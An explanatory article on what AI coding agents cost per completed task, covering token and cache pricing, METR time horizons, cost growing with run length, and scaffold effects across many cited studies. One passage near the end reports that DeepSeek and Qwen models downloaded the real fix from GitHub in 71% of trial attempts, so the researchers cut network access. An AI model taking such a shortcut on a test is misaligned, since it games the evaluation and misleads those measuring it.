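# Inference cost per completed task in AI systems, and whether it is rising or falling

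## Tokens, agents and time horizons

Inference is the running of a trained AI model to produce output. A chatbot's reply costs very little, but an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, can cost several dollars for a single programming job. The inference cost per completed task is what a user spends on all attempts, including failed ones, divided by the number of tasks finished correctly. People who follow the field disagree about whether this cost is rising or falling, and much of the disagreement comes from using "cost" for different measurements.

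### Tokens and their prices

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. An English token averages about three-quarters of a word. Companies sell access to their models through an API, an interface that lets other software call the model, and they charge by the token. *OpenAI API Pricing* (Lane, 2026) explains that OpenAI's price per token depends on the model and the kind of token.

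Input tokens are everything the model reads, including instructions, documents and the conversation so far. Output tokens are everything it writes, usually including the reasoning it does before it answers. Output tokens cost more because the model can process a long input in parallel but has to generate output one token at a time. Cached tokens are input tokens that the provider has already processed. When successive requests begin with the same long text, the provider can store the results of processing it and reuse them, and it charges far less for the reused tokens.

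The table gives list prices, in dollars per million tokens, for three Claude models from Anthropic and for models from OpenAI. The prices for Claude Fable 5.2 come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, those for the other two Claude models from Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), and those for OpenAI's models from the price tracker *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026).

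| Model | Input | Output | Cached input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 | $0.25 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $0.20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $0.20 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | $0.40 |

Anthropic also doubles the input and output prices of Fable 5.2 for a faster mode and adds 10% for work that has to run in the United States. Storing text in the cache costs more than sending it once, at $10 per million tokens for five minutes and $16 for an hour.

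Caching still pays off quickly. If an agent needs the same 100,000 tokens of program code at every step, the code costs 80 cents per step as ordinary input to Fable 5.2. With the five-minute cache, it costs $1.00 on the first step and 2 cents on each later step taken before the cache expires, so the user saves money by the second step.

The cached price has also fallen much more than the headline prices. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Anthropic kept input at $10 and output at $50 when it released Fable 5.1 in September 2026 but cut the cached price by 75%, which should make long-running agents cheaper. That cut implies an earlier cached price of about $1.00. With the November cut to 20 cents, cached tokens from Anthropic's top model are 80% cheaper than a few months earlier, while input and output are 20% cheaper.

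A model with cheaper tokens can still cost more per task. Franzen gives average costs per task on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a model's change to a real open-source project is good enough to accept. Fable 5.2 averaged $6.72 at its "High" effort setting (effort settings control how much work the model puts in). Opus 5.5's input and output tokens cost half as much, but it averaged $12.82 at its maximum setting for almost the same score, presumably because it used far more tokens per task. Fable at its maximum setting averaged $44.70 and scored worse than it did one setting lower.

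All of these are prices to the user, which can differ from what the provider spends. Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing give a rough view of the gap. In the last quarter of 2025, the company took in less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing infrastructure. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports revenue of $11.6 billion against $5.6 billion of compute costs in the second quarter of 2026, a ratio of 2.08. The ratio fell to 1.72 in the third quarter, which Anthropic attributed mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term computing capacity, according to the research firm Sacra. Sacra also warns against treating the ratio as a profit margin on inference, since the compute costs cover more than serving customers.

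The ratio is only a rough measure, but it tripled in half a year and then dropped, which is a reason not to infer providers' costs from their prices. A price cut can mean that the model has become cheaper to run or that the seller has accepted a thinner margin. Providers publish their prices but not their cost per token, so estimates of what an agent's work costs are nearly always estimates of what the user pays.

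### Agents and scaffolds

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. Developers make it an agent by adding a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, manages its input and determines when to call it again.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix an online shop that charges the wrong tax on refunds. The scaffold sends the model the request and a list of tools, including one for running commands and one for editing files. The model replies with a command that runs the shop's automatic tests. The scaffold executes the command, adds the result (two tests fail) to the record of the session, and calls the model again with the whole record. The model's next command opens the file that calculates refunds, and the scaffold adds the file's contents to the record. The model then writes a correction, and the scaffold applies it and reruns the tests. One still fails.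 After a second correction both pass, and the model replies that the task is finished. This whole sequence is one agent run, or attempt.

The model keeps no memory between calls, so the scaffold has to resend the record of the run with each call, and that record grows with every step. On a long run the model may process its early steps hundreds of times, which is why the price of cached tokens matters so much to people who run agents. A scaffold can also let one model delegate parts of the work to other models, each of which uses tokens of its own. Anthropic reports that in its tests Fable 5.2 could coordinate hundreds of these subagents, sometimes more than a thousand.

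A run can fail because the model declares success on a broken fix, or because it keeps working without making progress until it reaches its token budget, the most tokens the scaffold allows for one attempt. The user still pays for those tokens. The choice of scaffold affects both the chance of success and the cost.

### The time horizon

Testing whether harder tasks cost more requires a measure of difficulty. The most widely used one comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed rating each task by how long it takes a skilled human, and each model by the length of task it can complete.

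"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score automatically. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to rewrite part of a financial testing tool to run on graphics chips, with the aim of making it thirty times faster.

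METR then hired professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average and timed them on the tasks. It gave them generally the same instructions as the agents and asked them to work fast. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. The researchers estimated the length of tasks that had no timings.

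Next, agents attempted the same tasks, with about eight runs per task in the original study and six in METR's later evaluations, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Each run counts as a success or a failure. For tasks scored on a scale, the researchers set the pass mark at human level.

Finally they fitted a curve to each agent's results. It gives the probability of success on a task that takes a human time *t*:

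p(success) = σ( β × (log *h* − log *t*) )

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The values of *h* and β are those that best fit the agent's record. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so *h* is the task length at which the predicted probability of success is 50%, called the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

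In the original data, success rates fell fairly gradually as tasks got longer. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon for 80% success was four to six times shorter than the horizon for 50%. Assuming a typical ratio of five, an agent with a two-hour horizon for 50% success would complete 80% of 24-minute tasks, about 36% of four-hour tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks.

The time horizon is also an average over very different tasks. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Paying for repeated attempts therefore does not help on some tasks.

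The time horizon measures the difficulty of a task by the hours it would take a human. The most common mistake is to read it as the time an agent can work by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and METR does not publish exact running times because they vary so much with the provider and the setup. The horizon also does not measure tokens or money, so two models with the same horizon can cost very different amounts to run. MIT Technology Review has remarked on how often people misinterpret METR's chart, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

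Two more points of definition matter when considering cost. The human hours assigned to a task are those a capable newcomer would need, such as a freelancer who has never seen the project. When Kwa and colleagues compared people on repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A task must also be one connected piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up.

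Horizons have grown very fast, from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. Over that period, the horizon of the best models doubled roughly every seven months, or slightly more than tripled each year. Growth has since sped up. Before METR's latest update, its chart showed a doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America, or eightfold growth in a year. METR had flagged horizons above 16 hours as unreliable on its old set of tasks. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon.

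### Three questions about cost

With task length in hand, "is AI work getting cheaper?" splits into three questions.

The fixed-task cost is the lowest cost, at a given date, of completing a particular task or reaching a particular benchmark score. Tracking it over time shows whether the same task is getting cheaper.

The frontier-task cost is the cost of completing a task at the limit of what the best current model can do. Measuring whether it is rising means comparing different tasks over time, because the hardest feasible task changes as models improve.

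An agent's hourly cost is the cost of a task at its time horizon divided by the number of hours the task takes a human. If this figure falls over time, an hour's worth of human work is getting cheaper when an agent does it.

The cost of a fixed task can fall while the cost of a task at the frontier rises. Suppose, ignoring failed attempts, that the best agent today has a time horizon of two hours and does a two-hour task for $10. Later, the best agent has a horizon of 20 hours, and it does the same two-hour task for $2 and a 20-hour task for $160. The fixed-task cost has fallen by 80%, but the frontier-task cost has risen sixteenfold, and the frontier cost per hour of task length has risen from $5 to $8.

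The third answer reverses if the cost of a frontier task grows more slowly than the time horizon. The horizon grows tenfold in this example, so the hourly cost falls if the frontier-task cost grows less than tenfold. If the 20-hour task costs $60, for instance, the frontier-task cost has still risen sixfold, but the hourly cost has dropped to $3. Even in the first version, where the hourly cost rises to $8, the agent is far cheaper than a programmer who charges $50 an hour.

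## What one agent run costs

All three costs depend on the cost of a single agent run. Most of the tokens billed in that run are ones the model already read at an earlier step.

### How rereading adds up

Suppose a run starts with *S* tokens (instructions, descriptions of the tools, the task itself) and each step adds *a* tokens, made up of the model's reply and the output of the tool it called. Since the scaffold resends the whole record each time, the model reads *S* tokens at the first step, *S* + *a* at the second and *S* + 2*a* at the third. Over *n* steps it reads

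total input = *n* × *S* + *a* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

The first part grows in proportion to the number of steps. The second grows roughly with the square of that number and makes up most of the total in long runs.

A run that starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 2,000 per step uses 500,000 + 2,450,000 = 2.95 million input tokens over 50 steps, even though the record is only 108,000 tokens long at the last step. A 100-step run uses 10.9 million, or 3.7 times as many tokens for twice the steps.

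Real sessions look much like this. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues) covers about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex for their ordinary work. When the context (the text the model reads at a given step) grew, it grew by an average of about 1,700 tokens in Claude Code and 1,800 in Codex. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 13.5 million GitHub Copilot sessions from one week in June 2026. The median model call had 68,000 tokens of input and 247 of output, not counting the model's reasoning.

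Quadratic growth in cost is only a rule of thumb. According to exe.dev's *expensively quadratic*, cost depends on the length of the context times the number of calls, so two conversations that both reach 100,000 tokens can cost very different amounts. An agent that opens ten files one at a time rereads its history ten times, compared with once if it opens them all in one step. Agents mostly make one call at a time, since Zhu and colleagues counted an average of 1.2 tool calls per step.

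### With and without a cache

At Anthropic's list prices for Fable 5.2, the 50-step run costs $24.60 without caching: $23.60 for 2.95 million input tokens at $8 per million, and $1.00 for 25,000 output tokens at $40 per million. This assumes that the model writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens that each step adds. The averages in TraceLab were 690 for Claude Code and 415 for Codex.

With caching, each token goes into the cache once, at $10 per million, and the model rereads it on every later step at $0.20 per million. Storing 108,000 tokens costs $1.08. The other 2.84 million input tokens are rereads, which cost $0.57. Output still costs $1.00, so the run costs $2.65, which is 89% less than without caching.

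A cached price of 2.5% of the input price is unusually low. *Silent and Costly* gives the usual figure as roughly a tenth, which is also what Anthropic charged for its earlier model Claude Opus 4.8. The table shows both.

| | 50 steps | 100 steps | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 2.95 million | 10.9 million | 3.7× |
| Cost without caching | $24.60 | $89.20 | 3.6× |
| Cost with cached input at 80 cents (a tenth of the input price) | $4.35 | $12.63 | 2.9× |
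| Cost with cached input at 20 cents (Fable 5.2) | $2.65 | $6.22 | 2.3× |

Caching lowers the cost of rereading the conversation, but that cost still grows with the square of the number of steps. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), by an OpenAI engineer, explains that cache hits make the work of running the model grow linearly with the conversation instead of quadratically. The user still pays a small fee for every reread token, however. In *Watch out for cache read costs*, Alderson priced a 100-turn session that adds 5,500 tokens per turn. Cached rereading made up 76% of a $21.34 bill with Claude Opus 5 and 82% of a $36.20 bill with GPT 5.6 Sol. Alderson estimates that cutting the number of turns by 10% would save about 16%.

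In the worked example, rereading accounts for more than half of the bill after about 45 steps if cached input costs a tenth of the normal price. At Fable 5.2's cached input price, this takes about 195 steps.

These figures assume that the cache always works. *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) measured the savings on research questions that agents answered by searching the web, with 40 sessions for each model and setting. Caching cut the bill by 78% to 81% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, by 46% to 48% for GPT-4o, and by 28% to 41% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. To get a baseline without caching, the researchers put a unique code at the start of the instructions. This made the provider process everything afresh, because a cache hit needs an exact match from the first token onward.

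Developers can also cause cache misses by accident, for instance by starting the instructions with the current time. Bolin describes an early bug in Codex that did this by listing the agent's tools in an inconsistent order. Nothing visibly breaks when this happens, but the same work costs more.

Pauses also cost money, because providers do not keep the cache for long. In Copilot, Liu and colleagues found that about 90% of input came from the cache while an agent worked on its own. The share fell to 55% on the first call after a new user message, and to 8% after a switch of model. Most of the loss occurred when the user had been away for two to ten minutes. Zhu and colleagues estimate that cache misses after such pauses accounted for at most 12.8% of all spending in their sessions. Benchmark costs leave out this expense because the runs do not involve a user.

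Scaffolds also shorten the record through compaction. When the context gets long, the scaffold has the model summarize it and continues from the summary. Only 7.8% of Copilot sessions included compaction, but those sessions used 44% of all tokens. The median compaction removed 73% of the context.

Suppose the agent in the 100-step run compacts its context after step 50, from 110,000 tokens to 30,000. Total input then falls from 10.9 million tokens to about 7 million. Regular compaction limits the size of the context, so over a very long run total input grows in proportion to the number of steps. The saving can be small, though. At Fable 5.2's cached price, 3.9 million fewer input tokens save 78 cents, before subtracting the cost of writing the summary and caching the new context.

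### Eight models on the same 500 tasks

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents use on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which are real bug reports and requests from open-source projects, with tests that check the solution. Eight models attempted every task four times, for a total of 16,000 runs. The models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, and the Chinese models Qwen3-Coder and Kimi-K2. All ran in the same scaffold, OpenHands, which carried the full history forward from step to step. None of these models is current, so the patterns in the results matter more than the amounts.

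An average task used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single question about code, and 1,200 times as many as a chat about a coding problem. Input tokens made up most of the cost, even with caching. For Sonnet 4.5, rereading cached tokens was the largest cost in every phase of the work, from setup to the final checks. The cost of rereading rose gradually through a run. Costs jumped when the agent added something new, such as a newly opened file or test output.

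Input clearly makes up most of the tokens, but whether it makes up most of the cost depends on prices and the length of the run. In the TraceLab sessions, rereading accounted for 59.5% of the cost, new input for 29.2% and output for 11.2%, with cached input at a tenth of the normal price. If cached input had cost 2.5% of the normal price, as it does with Fable 5.2, the same sessions would have cost about 45% less, and rereading would have been only about 27% of the total. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) reports a very different split for the Chinese model Kimi K3 on short tasks, where the median run took between 12 and 38 steps. Output was 2.7% of the tokens but 51% of the cost. Trimming the input is therefore a good way to save money with some agents but nearly useless with others.

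Costs varied a great deal, both between tasks and between attempts at the same task. The most expensive task used about 7 million more tokens than the cheapest, averaged over runs. When one model attempted the same task four times, the most expensive attempt typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, though in the most extreme case it cost 30 times as much. The typical twofold difference is the more useful figure for planning a budget. Tasks with higher average costs also varied more in cost from run to run.

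Costs are even more skewed in everyday use because people ask for very different things. The median session in TraceLab cost 61 cents, but the mean was $9.70 because one session in a hundred cost $178 or more.

Spending more on a task did not reliably improve the result. Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each task by cost and compared their success rates. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then stopped improving, with signs of a decline among the most expensive runs. In the expensive runs, agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. This does not show that a tighter token budget would have raised accuracy, because a run that goes wrong early needs more steps to recover, so a bad start can cause both the high cost and the failure.

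Token use also differed between models on the same tasks, with Kimi-K2 and Sonnet 4.5 averaging over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. The models ranked in much the same order on the 230 tasks that all eight solved, which suggests that the difference wasn't simply due to some models persisting with harder problems. Kimi-K2 used the most tokens and had the lowest accuracy. Among the models that used more tokens, about half of all file operations repeated an operation on the same file.

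All the models failed on 100 of the tasks, and they generally used more tokens on those than on the tasks they all solved. The increase was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 and around 2 million for Kimi-K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that models cannot reliably detect when they can't solve a task, so they keep searching and retrying. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in Copilot, where 9% of user requests led to long loops of failed commands and retries, with a median of 36 model calls, about four times the usual number. Failed attempts can therefore cost more than successful ones, which matters when dividing by the success rate to get the cost of a completed task.

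Bai and colleagues' cost formula for GPT-5 charges cached input at a fifth of the input price, but the list prices they quote put it at a tenth. If they used the formula as printed, their dollar costs for OpenAI's models are too high. The token counts are unaffected.

### Human difficulty and token use

Experts have estimated how long a professional developer would need for each task in SWE-bench Verified. Bai and colleagues used these estimates to sort the tasks into three groups: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, and over an hour. Average token use rose with the estimate, but the correlation was weak (Kendall's tau of 0.32). This gives only weak support to an assumption behind many arguments about the cost of AI work, that a task which takes a person longer also costs an agent more.

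Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. A pair of tasks agrees if the one that experts rate as longer also uses more tokens, and otherwise it disagrees. Tau is the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree, so it runs from −1 to 1. Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.32 means that about 66% of pairs agree and 34% disagree, compared with the 50% agreement expected by chance.

Token use overlapped between the groups. About 6.7% of the tasks rated under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated over an hour, and 11.1% of the tasks rated over an hour used fewer tokens than the average task rated under 15 minutes.

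So the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to what an agent run on that task will cost. Average cost may still scale with that time, but showing this requires many tasks of each length. With only five or ten tasks of around two hours, for example, the average would depend heavily on which tasks the researchers picked.

The link between task length and cost may be stronger elsewhere, because these ratings are experts' guesses in broad categories rather than measured times, and they cover a narrow range. Only three of the 500 tasks had an estimate above four hours. METR's tasks range from seconds to many hours of human work, so the longer ones probably cost clearly more.

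Even a perfect correlation between human time and agent cost would not show how fast cost rises as tasks get longer. If a task that takes a person twice as long also takes an agent twice as many steps, the bill in the worked example is 2.3 to 3.6 times as high, depending on the cache. Cost would grow in proportion to human hours only if the number of steps grew more slowly than the hours, or if the agent kept its context short.

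### What the task description changes

Bai and colleagues gave different models the same description of each task. Smékal used one model, Kimi K3, and gave it twelve descriptions of each of five tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The model ran 15 times on each description at each of three effort settings, for 2,700 runs in total.

The full description had eight sections, including a user story (a short account of what the user needs and why) and acceptance scenarios (concrete cases that the finished code has to handle). Cutting everything except the heading and the user story raised the cost by 29.7% and the number of steps by 16.4%, but hardly changed the success rate. The size of the cost increase is uncertain, as the 90% interval runs from 5% to 59% and the 95% interval just includes zero. The increase also varied by task, and was 13% on one and 115% on another.

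Removing most single sections made no measurable difference to the cost. Leaving out the requirements, the edge cases or the assumptions changed it by only a few percent, and if anything lowered it. But runs without the acceptance scenarios took 7% more steps. Concrete detail seems to be what helps. At low effort, the realistic description that gave the cheapest runs on four of the five tasks was the raw output of the failing test, pasted in without explanation.

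As a check, Smékal also gave the model the finished fix and told it to apply the change without investigating or testing. Those runs cost between 5% and 19% as much as runs with the full description. So most of the money in an ordinary run goes into working out what to change and checking that it works.

The effort setting affected cost more than the wording of the description did. The average run cost 12 cents at low effort and 56 cents at maximum. Runs with the most expensive description cost 2.1 times as much as runs with the cheapest at low effort, and 1.6 times as much at maximum. The gap presumably narrowed because a model that reasons at length anyway can fill in what the description leaves out.

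No description clearly widened or narrowed the variation in cost between identical runs. Repeated runs had a typical geometric standard deviation of 1.34, so roughly two-thirds of them fell between the average divided by 1.34 and the average multiplied by 1.34. If costs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the most expensive of four runs with this spread should cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest. That is close to the twofold gap Bai and colleagues found with other models and another scaffold.

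### Predicting the bill

Part of a run's cost is therefore due to chance, but a user might still want an estimate in advance. Bai and colleagues let each agent explore the project and run commands, then had it estimate how many tokens it would use to fix the problem, instead of fixing it. The correlation between estimated and actual use never exceeded 0.39, and all eight models underestimated. Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 spent more than twice as much on the estimate as on the task, while GPT-5.2 spent less than 6% of the task's cost.

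Smékal measured costs instead of asking for estimates. The method uses four tasks to learn which descriptions and effort settings are relatively expensive, then makes one inexpensive run of a fifth task to find its general price level. This probe cost 11 cents on average and reduced the median error in predicting the cost of the task's other settings from 161% to 36%. Ten probes, costing $1.13 in total, reduced the error to 25%. With one probe, a user would still have to budget 1.9 times the predicted cost to be 90% sure of having enough.

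For runs at the same effort setting, the correlation between predicted and actual cost was 0.72 with one probe and 0.08 without. The probe predicted cost much better than the agents' own estimates did, but unlike those estimates, it required a complete attempt at the task. Kimi K3 solved four of the five tasks at least 98% of the time, so the probe would usually have already finished the job whose cost the user wanted to know. The method is more useful for repeated work, such as a nightly check of the same code, or for deciding whether a higher effort setting is worth its price.

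## How the scaffold and the token budget change measured cost

Bai and colleagues ran all eight of their models in OpenHands, so they measured what each model costs in that scaffold. Another scaffold might send longer instructions with every call, keep less of the record, or call the model several times before each action. The token budget also limits how much a failing run can cost. A measured cost therefore depends on the model, the scaffold and the budget.

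### Where scaffolds add model calls

METR makes most of its time-horizon measurements with two scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is the plain loop from the refund example, in which the model takes an action, receives the result and takes another. Each action needs one model call.

Triframe adds several model calls before every action. In the first, the model acts as an adviser and suggests a strategy. Parallel calls then propose actions, and further parallel calls rate the proposals. The scaffold carries out only the highest-rated proposal, but the user pays for all of them.

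The 50-step run from the previous section cost $2.65 at Fable 5.2's prices with caching. If Triframe makes six calls per step (one for advice, three for proposals and two for ratings) and each writes 500 tokens, the same run would cost $10.60, four times as much. This assumes that all six calls can share a cache. Without caching, the cost would rise sixfold, from $24.60 to $147.60. Triframe might need fewer steps, though, if it chooses better actions.

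The interface to the model can also change the token count. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it used an API that couldn't return several replies to one request. This made the scaffold use more tokens per action, so METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget up to that point.

Codex is a simple loop like ReAct with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code is also a loop, but its main agent can start subagents at any point to search the code or plan the next steps. The number of extra calls therefore depends on the model and varies from run to run.

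Both products also come with much more elaborate instructions than METR's scaffolds, and the model processes those instructions again at every call. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* ("harness" is another word for scaffold), Liu and Han (2026) measured 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions in Claude Code, but only 800 in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose one tool is a command line. Over 100 calls, that adds up to 1.66 million tokens for Claude Code and 80,000 for mini-SWE-agent. The difference costs about 32 cents at Fable 5.2's cached price, but $1.26 at a cached price of 80 cents per million tokens.

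### METR's comparison

In February 2026, METR tested whether AI companies' own scaffolds would give longer time horizons than its general ones. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared the results with its earlier measurements of Opus 4.5 with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens per attempt in both scaffolds, and GPT-5 had 16 million.

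Neither difference was statistically significant. METR checked this with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the existing results and recalculates the horizons each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so neither had a clear advantage. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so if either scaffold was better for GPT-5, it was probably Triframe.

Opus 4.5's score was still rising near the end of the token budget, so METR worried that Claude Code might need more tokens. When METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

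The test was not entirely fair to the commercial products, which people mostly use interactively. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, though no user was there to respond. METR also compared each product with whichever of its own two scaffolds seemed better for that model, which preliminary measurements suggested was ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. The gap had looked larger for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes in METR's scaffold and less than an hour in Codex, though the two sets of tasks were not identical.

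These results don't show which scaffold cost less, because METR published token budgets and a graph of scores against tokens, but no dollar costs. Two agents with the same budget can use different numbers of tokens, since an agent can finish early. Even the same number of tokens can cost different amounts, because a million output tokens from Fable 5.2 cost 200 times as much as a million cached ones. Two scaffolds with the same time horizon could easily differ severalfold in cost, as the Triframe example suggests.

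### The same model in different scaffolds

Measuring how much the scaffold affects cost requires experiments that hold the model fixed and record the spending. One early large effort, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, runs many agents on the same benchmarks and tracks their cost. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a total cost of about $40,000.

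Their most striking example comes from a benchmark of tasks on live websites. One agent cost $171 for the whole benchmark and another cost $1,577, with a difference in accuracy of just two percentage points. The first combined the scaffold SeeAct with GPT-5, and the second combined Browser-Use with Claude Sonnet 4, so the ninefold gap reflects the model and its prices as well as the scaffold.

In a cleaner comparison, Kapoor and colleagues ran the same models in both a general-purpose scaffold and one built for the benchmark. The general-purpose scaffold cost less in 20 of 24 cases but was usually less accurate. The costs are still doubtful because they charged full price for tokens used by SWE-Agent, the specialized scaffold for one of the benchmarks, even though it used caching. This makes SWE-Agent look more expensive than it was.

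There are few cost comparisons across scaffolds because they are expensive to run and the available records are limited. According to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), each of the seven leaderboard benchmarks it analyzed included only two scaffolds, and running a single agent on one of them could cost up to $2,829 before cache discounts. The public leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, had 23 scaffolds but no comparably detailed cost data.

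Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, reported a much larger effect. They ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Each model's success rate varied by at most eight percentage points across scaffolds, but token use varied far more. With Qwen, OpenCode used 1.15 million tokens per solved task, about 40 times as many as the 28,000 Goose used.

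The Goose figure is hard to believe. Qwen solved 48% of the tasks in Goose, so 28,000 tokens per solved task means about 13,500 per attempt. An attempt took 18 turns on average, or around 750 tokens per turn. Every call has to contain the task, a set of working instructions and the growing record, which together need far more than 750 tokens. Goose supplied only a single total, which probably leaves out most of the text reread on each call. Vats and Golev mention differences in token accounting as a possible contributor but consider the fortyfold ratio robust.

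The other two scaffolds, OpenCode and OpenHands, reported their tokens in the same way. OpenCode used 1.4 times as many tokens per solved task as OpenHands when both ran Qwen, and 1.8 times as many when both ran MiniMax. These ratios are more believable, though still uncertain with 50 tasks. Vats and Golev also quote a 65-fold gap in input tokens between two scaffolds running Opus 4.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which may have a similar explanation. Even a real fortyfold gap in tokens would produce a smaller gap in cost if most of the extra tokens came from the cache.

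Liu and Han's October 2026 study is the best evidence so far. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified, and repeated many of the runs unchanged to see how much results vary by chance. They calculated costs for five of the models from list prices, counting cached tokens separately. The table gives the average cost per attempt, in yuan for the Chinese models and dollars for Opus 5.5. The hard tasks are the 45 that experts had estimated would take a person over an hour.

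| Model and tasks | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash, hard tasks | ¥1.81 | ¥0.97 | ¥0.56 | 3.2 |
| HY4-Preview, hard tasks | ¥2.86 | ¥4.13 | ¥2.41 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, hard tasks | ¥0.98 | ¥1.02 | ¥0.66 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, hard tasks | ¥0.31 | ¥0.35 | ¥0.41 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 447 easier tasks | ¥0.143 | ¥0.148 | ¥0.147 | 1.03 |
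| Claude Opus 5.5, hard tasks | $0.42 | $0.39 | $0.39 | 1.08 |

The large gap for GLM-5.3-Flash appeared again in the repeat run, at 4.0. The extra spending brought little improvement. Over both runs, the model passed 41 of 90 attempts in Claude Code and 36 of 90 in OpenCode, a difference that chance could explain.

No scaffold was cheapest for every model. OpenCode cost the least with GLM-5.3-Flash and the most with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks. Mini-SWE-agent has by far the shortest instructions, yet it was the most expensive scaffold for two of the models. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash it took 141 steps, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and it never shortens the conversation history. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Mini-SWE-agent and Claude Code took about the same number of steps, but Claude Code cost more because it sent more text at each step, including its long instructions and the model's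 earlier reasoning.

The choice of scaffold hardly affected cost for Opus 5.5, the only frontier model with costs in all three scaffolds. If its runs vary as much as those Smékal measured, two averages over 45 attempts would typically differ by about 5% by chance, so the 8% gap could well be noise. But these runs cost only around 40 cents each, and the scaffold could make much more difference on work that takes hours, with frequent compaction and many subagents.

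Internet access could also badly distort measured costs, because it lets models download a known fix, and applying one cost far less than an ordinary run in Smékal's check. In Liu and Han's early trials, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the real fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts, so the researchers discarded those trials and cut off the network.

### More structure does not always cost more

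Extra calls before each action can save steps later, so they may not raise the total cost. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested three scaffolds with five models on questions that require web searches and file reading. The first scaffold was ReAct, the second had separate planner, actor and rater roles, loosely following Triframe, and the third wrote a complete plan and then carried it out.

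On the harder questions, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 8.8 for the three-role scaffold and 6.4 for the planner. ReAct also produced the most output. This may be partly because it had to operate a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool.

The two structured scaffolds had identical tools, so they make a fairer comparison. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, a correct answer to a harder question cost 41 cents in the three-role scaffold and 23 cents with the planner. Some of that gap is because the three-role scaffold was less accurate, at 75% compared with 86% for the planner. The cost per attempt was about 31 cents with the three-role scaffold and 20 cents with the planner. Starace calculated these costs from logged tokens, which can miss charges for web searches that the model's provider runs.

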